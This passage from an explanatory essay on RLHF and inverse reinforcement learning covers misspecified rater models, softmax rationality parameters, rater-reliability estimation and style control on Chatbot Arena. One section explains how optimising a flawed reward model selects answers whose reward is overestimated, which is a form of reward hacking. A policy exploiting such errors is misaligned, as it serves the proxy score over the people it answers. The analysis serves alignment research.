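| 30, 29, 0 | 1,410 | Right | 0 |
| 2.9, 3, 0 | 0.02 | First two swapped | 0.1 |
| 3, 2.9, 4 | 16 | Worst answer first | 3 |

The first analyst has by far the largest error in the reward, but that error is harmless because multiplying every value by 10 changes no decision. The last column shows a form of regret, the value lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one.

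The right measure of the harm from a wrong model of errors depends on what the analyst will do with the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) use the squared error in the reward's parameters, because the reward may later guide an AI in a new environment, where a small error could cause a large loss.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that squared error can be tiny even when the order of the options is completely reversed. For example, if two options are worth 0.01 and 0 but are estimated at 0 and 0.01, the error is very small, yet the wrong option looks better. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank all possible policies. The distance they define is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if one is the reverse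 of the other, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. The largest possible regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times this distance.

### A small modelling error with a large effect

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a model of a person by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour. This is the average log-ratio of an action's real probability to its probability under the model, so it is 0 for a perfect model. Their first theorem shows that for any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any set of data, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the one the analyst infers.

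In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers earn more. The analyst sees a single pick, close to 1, and infers that θ is close to 1, when it is actually close to 0. The person chooses by softmax, except that when θ is below 0.001, they are about a billion times likelier than softmax predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around the one the analyst saw. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they still pick from it less than once in a thousand times, so the exception hardly affects their behaviour overall, even though it explains the only pick the analyst saw.

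Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the quirk has to match the data exactly. More data would also help in the example, because a few dozen further picks would nearly all follow the ordinary softmax pattern and would point to a low θ.

Their second theorem limits the harm:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

Here θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ is the inferred one, and the divergence is an average over the situations that the person reaches. The theorem requires the log-probability of every action, plotted against the reward parameters, to curve downwards everywhere by at least c. It also assumes that the data would determine the reward if the model were right.

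For example, suppose answer A is worth θ = 1 more than answer B, and a rater with β = 1 has a habit that adds 0.2 to the log-odds of choosing A. The rater picks A 76.9% of the time, while the analyst's model predicts 73.1%, a divergence of 0.0037. This small modelling error causes a small reward error that more data won't remove: even with unlimited data, the analyst infers a gap of 1.2 instead of 1, so the squared error is 0.04. If θ can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, c is about 0.09 and the theorem's upper bound on the squared error is about 0.08.

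The condition fails in some simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6. A person who goes up could therefore have a θ in either range, and a slight modelling error might lead the analyst to pick the wrong one.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be too weak to use. If the analyst is wrong about how much the person discounts the future, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

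2 × number of actions × largest reward × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where γ* is the person's discount factor and γ̃ is the assumed one. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this allows a divergence of 500. In their gridworlds the unknown reward lay between 1 and 4, so a divergence of 500 would guarantee nothing unless c were above 100.

The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In three gridworlds, simulated people either underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about the future. In versions of Lunar Lander, they misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly. In each case, the reward error grew steadily with the divergence.

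Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity. They trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then mixed this policy into a near-optimal one in increasing proportions, to simulate a model of people that improves over time. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the mixture got closer to the human policy.

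This is an easy test. Mixing the right answer into the model shrinks all of its errors at once, whereas a researcher usually fixes one bias at a time and may remove one that was cancelling out another. Each experiment also had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, so there were few ways to be badly wrong.

### Which false assumptions are safe

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an analyst who has unlimited data and finds a reward that explains the person's policy perfectly under the assumed model. They ask when that reward is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly, or at least to have the same best policies as the true reward.

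| Assumed model | Ranks all policies correctly if | Has the right best policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Never | The model is exactly right |
| Softmax choice | Only β is wrong | The person takes the best action most often in every situation |
| Maximum causal entropy | Only the weight on randomness is wrong | No simple condition |

Using the wrong β in a softmax model only rescales the inferred reward, which does not change the ranking. Any other false assumption can make the full ranking wrong. One such assumption is that β is the same in every situation, and Regan's chess data suggest that it varies.

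The condition for finding the best policies is much looser. The person must have some chance of taking every action, and must take the best action (or each of the best, if several tie) more often than any worse one. Carelessness of any degree satisfies this, even if it varies between situations, so the errors average out in these cases.

Alice's trip to the doughnut shop violates the condition, because she usually makes the wrong choice when she is next to the shop. The portal test by Kim and colleagues also violates it, and the theory fits their finding that adding demonstrators barely helped maximum-entropy IRL.

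RLHF penalizes the policy for moving away from the earlier model, so the sizes of the differences in value matter, as well as which policy is best.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

In 2022, Skalse and Abate showed that none of the standard models is guaranteed to find the best policies if the analyst has the wrong discount factor. Their 2024 paper shows that even a nearly correct factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking, although they had earlier presumed that it would give one.

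The theorem concerns potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to s′, where Φ is any function of the situation. This moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing how someone with discount factor γ ranks policies. A behavioural model is ε-robust to a second one if any reward it infers is within a distance ε of the true reward, whether the behaviour comes from the first model or the second. (Two further conditions require that the models differ and that the first can explain whatever the second produces.) The theorem is:

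*Let f_γ be a behavioural model whose predictions do not change under potential shaping with γ. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, then f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to f_γ₂ for any ε < 0.5, in any environment where some choice affects what happens next. This holds whatever discount factor is used to measure the distance.*

All three standard models fit this description. Skalse and Abate explain the result with a choice between going straight to a destination and stopping somewhere on the way. Here are two possible rewards for such a choice:

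| | Direct route | Detour, first step | Detour, second step | Detour's value at γ = 0.90 | Detour's value at γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward B | 1 | 180 | −200 | 180 − 180 = 0 | 180 − 178 = 2 |

A person with a discount factor of 0.90 behaves identically under both rewards, so their behaviour can't show which one they have. An analyst who believes the factor is 0.89 thinks the two rewards lead to opposite choices, and cannot know which reward to report.

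Reward B is strange because it has two huge amounts that almost cancel. If no amount could exceed 10, the change in discount factor could shift the detour's value by at most 0.1, and the direct route would stay ahead. Hong and colleagues' gridworlds excluded rewards like B in advance, while Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward and report the worst case, which largely explains why their conclusions are so different. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some rewards could restore robustness, but the analyst would have to be sure of not ruling out the true one.

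Limiting the overall size of the reward does not solve the problem, because the part that decides behaviour may still be tiny. A person with such a reward would choose almost at random, and a small error in the model could reverse the inferred preference. Acting on the reversed preference does little harm if the person is nearly indifferent, but it could do a lot of harm if they care a lot and choose carelessly.

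Wrong beliefs about the environment cause similar problems. Suppose someone is crossing ice, where a step to the right is equally likely to take them straight right, up and right, or down and right. One possible reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1 per step, so the person goes right either way. A robot that never slips should go right under the first reward function and avoid going right under the second.

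Analysts can also be wrong about what the person could have done. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier research in which assuming the wrong set of options was sometimes catastrophic. For instance, if a chair blocked the way across a rug, an analyst can't infer how much the person cares about the rug from the fact that they walked around it.

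Some of these dangers are smaller for chatbots. Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods treat each prompt as independent and each answer as a single action. The rater then has no future to discount or next situation to predict, and sees both options. But the reward model has far more unknown numbers to fit than a gridworld with only one. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA, for example, 4,096 numbers represent each prompt and answer, and a linear reward model has a weight for each number.

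### The cost of a wrong β

A wrong β is harmless with unlimited data, but it can do damage when there are only a few observations. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a grid with squares of four colours, where the unknown reward gave each colour a value. The analyst received five pieces of feedback from a simulated person and assumed a β of 1. The policy based on the inferred reward did badly when the person's real β was much lower, but when it was higher, the policy did almost as well as if the analyst had known it.

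This asymmetry arises because assuming a high β makes every mistake look like strong evidence. Suppose a rater cares only about accuracy. In each of nine pairs, the answers are equally polite but one is more accurate by 1, and the rater picks the more accurate one. In a tenth pair, one answer is more accurate by 3 and the other is more polite by 3, and the rater mistakenly picks the more polite one. Before seeing these choices, an analyst thinks the rater is equally likely to care only about accuracy or only about politeness.

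| Assumed β | Analyst's confidence that the rater values accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.8 (the best fit if accuracy is the goal) | 62% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.01% |

With a low β, the analyst is too cautious but still favours the right explanation. With a high β, one mistake outweighs nine correct choices, because the mistake is nearly impossible under the accuracy theory, whereas each correct choice is a coin toss under the politeness theory. Assuming a 10% chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, prevents this. The analyst would then be 94% confident in the accuracy theory even at a β of 5.

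The rewards in this example have a fixed size. Standard RLHF fits the scale of the scores to the data, so using the same wrong β for everyone matters much less there. It still matters when developers combine feedback from careful and careless raters, or different kinds of feedback.

The cost also depends on how it is measured. Ghosal and colleagues found that underestimating β increased the squared error in the reward but barely increased the regret.

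They also tested whether a well-chosen β can make up for systematic mistakes. They estimated β from feedback on tasks with known rewards, then applied it to simulated people with various biases. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is as bad as acting at random. For a simulated person who was both impatient and too focused on the most intense moment of an experience, a β of 1 gave a regret of 0.37, the fitted β gave 0.11, and a perfect model of the biases gave 0.05. These averages are uncertain by about 0.1, so the last two may not really differ.

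Fitting β did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. When optimism was strong, the softmax model fit the person's behaviour about equally badly under every candidate reward, so no value of β could identify the right one.

Chan and colleagues' results are less favourable to softmax. In their simulations, wrongly assuming softmax did far more harm than any change in the kind of irrationality. One simulated person could see only four steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward, unaware of a better one further off. An analyst who assumed softmax concluded that the distant reward couldn't be much better. Chan and colleagues fixed the assumed β at 10, so overconfidence may explain some of the harm, and fitting β might have reduced it.

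Ghosal and colleagues' test with real people had only seven participants, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people got nearly right anyway. Fitting β helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request, because a program that overestimates the quality of people's demonstrations requests too many of them.

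### What optimisation does to errors

Optimising an inferred reward makes its errors worse, because the options with the highest inferred reward tend to be ones whose reward was overestimated.

Suppose a developer generates several answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. In the first case, the answers' true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score adds an independent random error with the same standard deviation. In the second case, the scores are correct for 99% of answers, but the other 1% have a flaw that the reward model scores as a strength. These flawed answers have a true value of −3 and a score of 6.

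| Answers generated | Random errors: winner's score | Random errors: winner's true value | Rare flaw: chance that a flawed answer wins | Rare flaw: winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 63% | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | over 99.9% | −3.0 |

With random errors, half of the winner's score is luck. The developer would overestimate the result and miss the best answer, which among 100 is worth 2.5 on average, but searching harder would still help. With the rare flaw, a short search helps but a long one is disastrous, even though the average squared error is lower than with random errors (0.81 compared with 1). The damage depends on which answers have the errors, because a long search selects the answers with the worst ones.

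RLHF penalizes departures from the earlier model to try to limit this damage. If the penalty has strength τ, training would ideally multiply each answer's original probability by exp(score/τ) and rescale.

In the example with the rare flaw, a τ of 1 would raise the share of flawed answers from 1% to 71%. A τ of 3 would hold it to 7%, but the average true value would reach only about 0.1, because the penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving τ, so an error in the scale of the reward can do harm here too.

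A test on ordinary answers could easily miss the problem. In the same example, both answers in a random pair are free of the flaw 98% of the time, so the reward model would pick the better answer in about 98% of pairs. To find the flaw, developers need people to check the answers that score highest after optimisation.

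## Can rater reliability be estimated without known right answers?

When careful and careless raters judge different answers, a pooled reward model can rank the answers wrongly, but knowing each rater's β is enough to correct the ranking. Suppose a careful rater (β = 2) judges answer A, which is better than a reference answer by 1, and a careless rater (β = 0.5) judges answer B, which is better by 3. The log-odds of preferring each answer to the reference are 2 for A and 1.5 for B, so the pooled model scores A above B. Dividing each figure by the rater's β recovers the true differences, 1 and 3.

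Random assignment would also prevent the error, but developers may want to avoid it, for example to save doctors for medical questions. Even with random assignment, knowing each rater's β would let a developer give more weight to careful raters' picks and correct the spacing that pooling distorts.

β is hard to estimate because developers rarely know the right answers. They usually infer each rater's reliability from how well that person's judgments agree with the other raters' judgments.

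### Inferring accuracy from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes the classic method, which was developed to estimate how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes when nobody knows the patient's true response. The algorithm uses the current estimates of each person's accuracy to calculate how likely each possible answer is to be right, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate everyone's accuracy. It repeats these two steps.

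Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each judge the same 100 comparisons, and every comparison has one right answer. All three agree on 47. Ann disagrees with the other two on 11, Ben on 21 and Cal on 21. If the majority is always right, Ann's accuracy is 89%, and Ben and Cal are each 79% accurate.

Ann disagrees with Ben and Cal on 11 comparisons. Either she is wrong and they are both right, which has a relative probability of 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069, or she is right and they are both wrong, which has a relative probability of 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039. The majority is therefore only 64% likely to be right. The algorithm gives Ann partial credit for these comparisons, takes some away from Ben and Cal, and repeats the calculation with the new accuracies.

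| | Majority vote | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's accuracy | 89% | 88% | 89% | 95% |
| Ben's and Cal's accuracy | 79% | 75% | 73% | 70% |
| Chance that the majority is right when Ann disagrees | 64% | 54% | 47% | 22% |

The algorithm ends up trusting Ann over the other two combined. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure", and the slowness shows here.

With three raters, the final numbers can also be calculated directly from the agreement rates. Let x be 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If two raters err independently, 2 × (their agreement rate) − 1 equals the product of their x values. Ann agrees with Ben 68% of the time and with Cal 68%, while Ben and Cal agree 58% of the time. The three products are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16, so Ann's x² is 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.16 = 0.81. Her x is therefore 0.9 and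 her accuracy is 95%.

This calculation needs at least three raters, because two raters have only one agreement rate, which can't determine two accuracies. Accuracies of 5%, 30% and 30% would fit the data equally well, so the analyst again has to assume that raters generally do better than chance.

The full method gives each rater a table of error rates instead of a single accuracy. If C(t, k) is the chance that a rater gives label k when the truth is t, and π(t) is how common t is, the two steps are

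P(truth is t) ∝ π(t) × product of C(t, label given) over the raters,

C(t, k) = expected number of times the rater said k when the truth was t / expected number of times the truth was t.

The table can represent someone who often calls a tie when one answer is better, which a single accuracy can't.

### Adding reliability to Bradley–Terry

Dawid and Skene's method treats every comparison separately, so it needs several raters per comparison. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, relaxed this requirement by combining it with the Bradley–Terry model. If other people prefer A to B and B to C, a rater who prefers C to A has probably made a mistake, even if nobody else compared that pair. In their model, Crowd-BT, the chance that rater k prefers item i to item j is

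ηₖ × σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + (1 − ηₖ) × σ(sⱼ − sᵢ),

where s is an item's score and ηₖ is the chance that the rater reports the true preference. At η = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At η = 0.5 the rater's picks have no effect on the scores, and at η = 0 each pick counts as a vote for the other item.

An η below 1 describes a different fault from a low β. A rater with a low but positive β still gets very obvious pairs right, while a rater with an η of 0.9 gets about 10% of them wrong. Christiano and colleagues assumed a fixed 10% chance of a random answer, which is the same as giving every contractor an η of 0.95.

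Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 12,728 judgments by 624 people, who compared the reading difficulty of 491 documents. It put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley–Terry. The gain was small, but the raters were known to be fairly good and averaged only about 20 judgments each. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) develops a Bayesian version of the same idea.

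### When the majority is wrong

Chen and colleagues also simulated raters of varying quality ranking 100 items. The table shows the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| Average chance that a rater is right | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, starting from perfect raters | Crowd-BT, starting from five known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 67% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
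| 33% | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 17% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

When most raters were wrong, estimating their reliability made a bad ranking worse, because the method gave more weight to people who agreed with the wrong majority. Scoring each rater on five pairs with known answers fixed this. This gives only a rough estimate of a rater's accuracy, but here it was enough to keep the method from reaching the reversed solution.

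Raters who are usually wrong are probably rare. A more realistic danger is that good raters share a particular mistake. This would break the main assumption behind both methods, which is that, given the right answer, one rater's error does not make another's more likely.

Suppose that in 30 of 100 comparisons, the wrong answer sounds more confident than the right one. Ben and Cal fall for it every time and Ann never does. All three are right about the other 70. Ben and Cal always agree, so the algorithm concludes that both are perfect:

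| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100% | 70% |
| Ben | 70% | 100% |
| Cal | 70% | 100% |

The weighting is worse than a plain vote here because the algorithm treats the wrong answer as certain, while a 2-to-1 vote would at least show a developer that someone disagreed. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a similar failure in combining AI-generated solutions, where voting amplifies errors if the correct solution is in the minority.

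*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) instead proposes scoring raters on whether they repeat their own judgments at a later time, under a different framing or with the answers in a different order, and giving less weight to those who don't. This wouldn't penalise Ann for disagreeing with the others. But Ben and Cal would also get perfect scores, because they fall for confident answers every time.

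### Rater-specific β in RLHF

In RLHF, the usual way to represent reliability is to give each rater their own β in the Bradley–Terry formula, as Liu and colleagues set out in their survey. Developers can estimate the βs together with the reward, up to a common scale.

A rater may be more careful about law than about music. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) therefore gives each rater a separate β for each topic. Its theory assumes these values are known, but the paper suggests estimating them from past judgments in practice. This leaves less data for each estimate, since a rater with 200 judgments across ten topics has an average of only 20 per topic.

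*E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models understand emotion, has the same problem because it estimates a separate reliability for each rater on each dimension of emotion. It assumes a typical reliability of about 0.83 and adjusts each estimate to fit the data. The paper describes these reliabilities as model estimates and not independent measures of accuracy, which is true of all the methods above.

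*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β between comparisons, lowering it where a cognitive bias is likely. This reduces the influence of a biased choice but still counts it in favor of the option chosen.

### Choosing which rater to ask

Developers who know each rater's β can also use it to decide who should judge what. The most careful rater is not always the best choice. The information one judgment gives about the size of a gap in value is β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the rater's chance of picking the better answer.

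| True gap | Information from a rater with β = 2 | Information from a rater with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.037 |

The careful rater is about seven times as informative as the careless one for a gap of 1. But for a gap of 3, the careless rater is nearly four times as informative, because the careful one almost always picks the better answer, which reveals little about how much better it is.

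Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, make the same point and build a system that decides when to ask for a judgment and whom to ask. The system plans several steps ahead and accounts for each rater's fee. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) had proposed a simpler rule that considers only the next question.

Freedman and colleagues tested their system on a simulated task of recommending conferences to a student, with three professors as raters. The system learned the papers' values more accurately, and earned more reward, when it could choose which professor to ask than when it was given one at random. But the professors' βs were 0, 0.01 and 50, so two of the three were nearly useless and the choice was bound to matter. At β = 0.01, measuring the difference in value between two items with a standard error of 1 would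 take about 40,000 judgments of that pair.

They also show how to estimate β by having every rater judge the same pair. In simulations with two raters, the mean squared error was 0.061, a typical error of about 0.25 on a scale where the better rater is at 1. That is accurate enough to tell a random rater from a reliable one, but not to make finer distinctions.

Liu, Shi and Sun pick the combination of question and rater that most reduces the overall uncertainty in the reward. Chen and colleagues also chose the question and rater together, and reached 90% of their best accuracy with 3% of the labelling cost. Their system uses part of its budget to test raters on pairs whose order already seems clear. When they removed the incentive to test raters in a simulation, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because unreliable raters were getting too many of the pairs.

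Choosing raters by estimated β can also entrench a mistake. In the example with the confident answers, Ann would get fewer questions and have less chance to show that she was right. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates could exclude particular groups of people. A rater who simply has different values could lose work in the same way.

### Tests on preference data

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's method to two datasets of human judgments. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons with about four judgments each, and records which of its 227 raters made each judgment. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons but doesn't record who judged them, so Huang and colleagues treated each judgment's position in the list, from first to sixth, as if it identified a rater.

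Their method estimates which answer is better, or whether the two are tied, and drops the ties. It then gives more weight to comparisons on which the reliable raters agree, though under their formula a comparison that splits the raters evenly still counts a little more than half as much as a unanimous one.

They used the results to train two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with three training methods. They then measured how often each model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks. Across both datasets, 32 of the 36 scores were higher than with a plain vote and four were lower. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant.

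For one combination of model, dataset and training method, they also tested the parts separately:

| Training data | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Plain vote, without judgments that raters marked as unsure | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Plain vote, with weights for agreement | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated labels | 37.5% | 45.4% |
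| Estimated labels, with weights for agreement | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Estimating the labels seems to have helped more than weighting them. But on Arena-Hard, asking raters whether they were sure did almost as well as estimating the labels. Arena-Hard has only 500 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

It is less clear that the method works by finding the reliable raters. It classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under a plain vote, which left about a fifth fewer pairs for training. Some of the gain may come from dropping close calls, which a developer could do without estimating anyone's reliability. A fair test would compare the method with dropping the same number of pairs using vote counts alone.

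The HelpSteer2 results strengthen this suspicion. The method improved most scores there too, even though a position in a list may combine judgments by many different people. Huang and colleagues argue that the positions still capture real differences, because some are associated with higher scores or larger gaps between the two answers. That is possible, but then the gains aren't evidence that the method identified reliable individuals. The largest gains also came where training had failed, and the method only partly recovered the loss. In one case, training on the plain vote cut a model's unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.6% to 12.3%, and the new method raised it only to 25.6%.

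On MultiPref, the estimated reliability scores averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues found that scores below 0.4 mostly belonged to people who had judged very few comparisons. A developer who dismissed those raters would often be doing so because there was too little data about them. MultiPref includes domain experts, so a simple check would be whether they score higher than the other raters.

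Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tried a different correction, for raters who use a 0-to-100 scale differently. The method fits each rater's scores as

score = slope × reward + offset,

and pulls the slope and offset towards the average when the rater has given few scores. A rater with a low slope responds weakly to differences in reward, much like someone with a low β.

Correcting each person's slope and offset reduced the error in predicting scores by 8.6% among 1,394 people in PRISM. It could not change the accuracy of predicting which answer a person would prefer, which stayed at 68.3%, because a positive slope and an offset leave the order of two answers unchanged. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which cancel when one person compares two answers. Correcting the slopes alone reduced the error by only 0.7%.

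On MultiPref, the gain was 0.5%, although Raj's formula had predicted 18%. Raj attributes the miss to MultiPref's ordered categories, which violate the formula's assumption that differences between raters are normally distributed. Raj does report that retraining two models on pairs relabeled with the corrected scores improved their preference predictions by about 9 and 13 percentage points. The 9-point gain comes from a single training run.

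The choice of formula for combining votes also mattered in a test outside RLHF. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) trained classifiers on simulated crowd votes. Classifiers trained on labels from Dawid and Skene's method scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher on F1, a standard accuracy measure, than those trained on majority votes. A simpler rule that weights votes by reliability did no better than the majority with three or five votes per item, and only 0.6 points better with seven.

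With three votes, one rater can overrule the other two only if that rater's weight exceeds their combined weight. This can't happen if the weights are accuracies between 50% and 100%, which may explain the tie. Dawid and Skene's method in effect uses log-odds as weights, so Ann, who is 95% accurate, gets a weight of 2.9, while Ben and Cal, who are each 70% accurate, get 0.85 each.

### What chess has that raters lack

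Chess ratings come from wins and losses, so a player who keeps winning with an unpopular move still gains rating points. But when reliability is estimated from agreement among raters, a rater who keeps making an unpopular but correct choice looks less reliable.

In Yang's study of *Through the Ages*, good players favoured Pyramids, a poor card. If Yang had measured skill by how often players chose the same cards as everyone else, those who avoided Pyramids would have looked weaker, and the correction for skill would have hidden the mistake it was meant to find.

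A developer can estimate each rater's reliability by mixing questions with known answers into the ordinary comparisons and scoring the rater on them. Twenty such questions give only a rough estimate, because someone who is right 80% of the time could score anywhere from 60% to 100%. With a hundred questions, the range narrows to about 72% to 88%.

The questions also have to include the kind of mistakes the developer is worried about. Ben and Cal would get full marks on a test without any confident wrong answers, whereas a test with the right proportion of them would show that Ann is the reliable one. Even then, the developer should hold the measured accuracies fixed or include the known answers in the fit. If Ann scored 99% and the algorithm used the scores only as a starting point, it would go back to rating Ben and Cal as more reliable, because that fits their perfect agreement better.

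Chen and colleagues suggest that without an expert, developers could treat the right answer for a pair as known if more than ten people have judged it and at least 90% of them agree. This can catch people who click at random, but it brings back the problem of shared mistakes, since a mistake that nearly everyone makes would be treated as the right answer.

Expert checks avoid this as long as the experts don't make the same mistake, but they are expensive. If experts checked a random 5% of MultiPref, or about 520 comparisons, they would cover only about nine judgments per rater, too few to score individuals. But the checks would estimate the majority's error rate to within about three percentage points. A small budget for experts is therefore better spent on measuring the errors raters share than on ranking the raters.

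Some tasks produce results that can be used to score raters without anyone else's opinion, much as game results are used to score chess players. A rater can say which of two programs is better before anyone runs the tests, or which of two forecasts is more likely before the event. Freedman and colleagues do something similar in a simulated vaccine trial where the "raters" are COVID-19 tests, setting each test's β from published studies of how often it detects real infections.

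Where developers can verify results, however, they can often train on the results directly, without a rater. Verified tasks are mainly useful for measuring people whose judgment developers want to use on other tasks, and this works only if reliability carries over. It may not. In Regan's chess data, the same players performed at very different levels in different kinds of position. Similarly, a rater who spots bugs well may be careless about whether an explanation is clear. To test this, developers could have the same people judge both kinds of task and ask experts to check a sample of the explanations.

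## Can what sways raters be separated from what they value?

Estimating each rater's reliability can't reveal a bias that most raters share, such as Ben and Cal's weakness for confident answers. Another approach is to measure the features that sway people, such as an answer's length, and adjust the comparisons for them, much as Pav adjusted chess results for ratings.

Length strongly affects which answer people choose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on the choices of people using the company's chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (Users could declare a tie.) They also favoured richer formatting and, more surprisingly, answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of careful thought.

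Tone and order may also sway raters. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, suspected that emojis and a positive tone were helping some chatbots in public rankings, so they added both to the features they adjusted for. None of these features measures whether an answer sounds confident, so analysts cannot adjust for that without measuring it first.

### Comparing models at equal style

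On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors enter a prompt and choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the site's operators at the time, adds a term for style:

log(p / (1 − p)) = s_A − s_B + γ·z.

Here p is the chance that model A's answer wins, s_A and s_B are the models' scores, z lists the differences in style between the two answers, and γ lists the weight on each difference. Fitting the scores and weights together gives scores that compare the models at equal style, where z is zero.

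LMSYS used four features: length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their sum, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. It then rescaled the features to make their weights comparable. Length had a weight of 0.249, and none of the others exceeded 0.031. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, one that was longer by one unit of the rescaled difference would win 56% of the time.

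The table shows how some models' ranks changed. Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to seventh.

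The feature responsible is harder to identify. Length had by far the largest weight, yet adjusting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than adjusting for length alone. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. The regression can attribute one feature's effect to another that is correlated with it, so the combined adjustment is more trustworthy than the estimate for any single feature.

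Arena still publishes style-controlled rankings. In 2026, the user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent model was missing from the public dataset, and a maintainer added it. But the adjustment doesn't transfer automatically to other tasks. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators went back to ranking search models without style control in August 2025, because style had different effects there and they wanted to study them first.

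In May 2026, Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each of two other biases. It had begun turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two random models. In these comparisons, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. The term for the left-hand answer works like the one for White's first-move advantage in Pav's chess regression.

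When raters favour the answer on the left, randomly choosing which answer goes there keeps the bias from favouring either model, but the bias still makes the models look more alike. Suppose one model's better answers add 1 to its log-odds of winning, and being on the left also adds 1. The better model wins 88% of the time on the left and 50% on the right, or 69% overall, instead of the 73% it would win without the bias.

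### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

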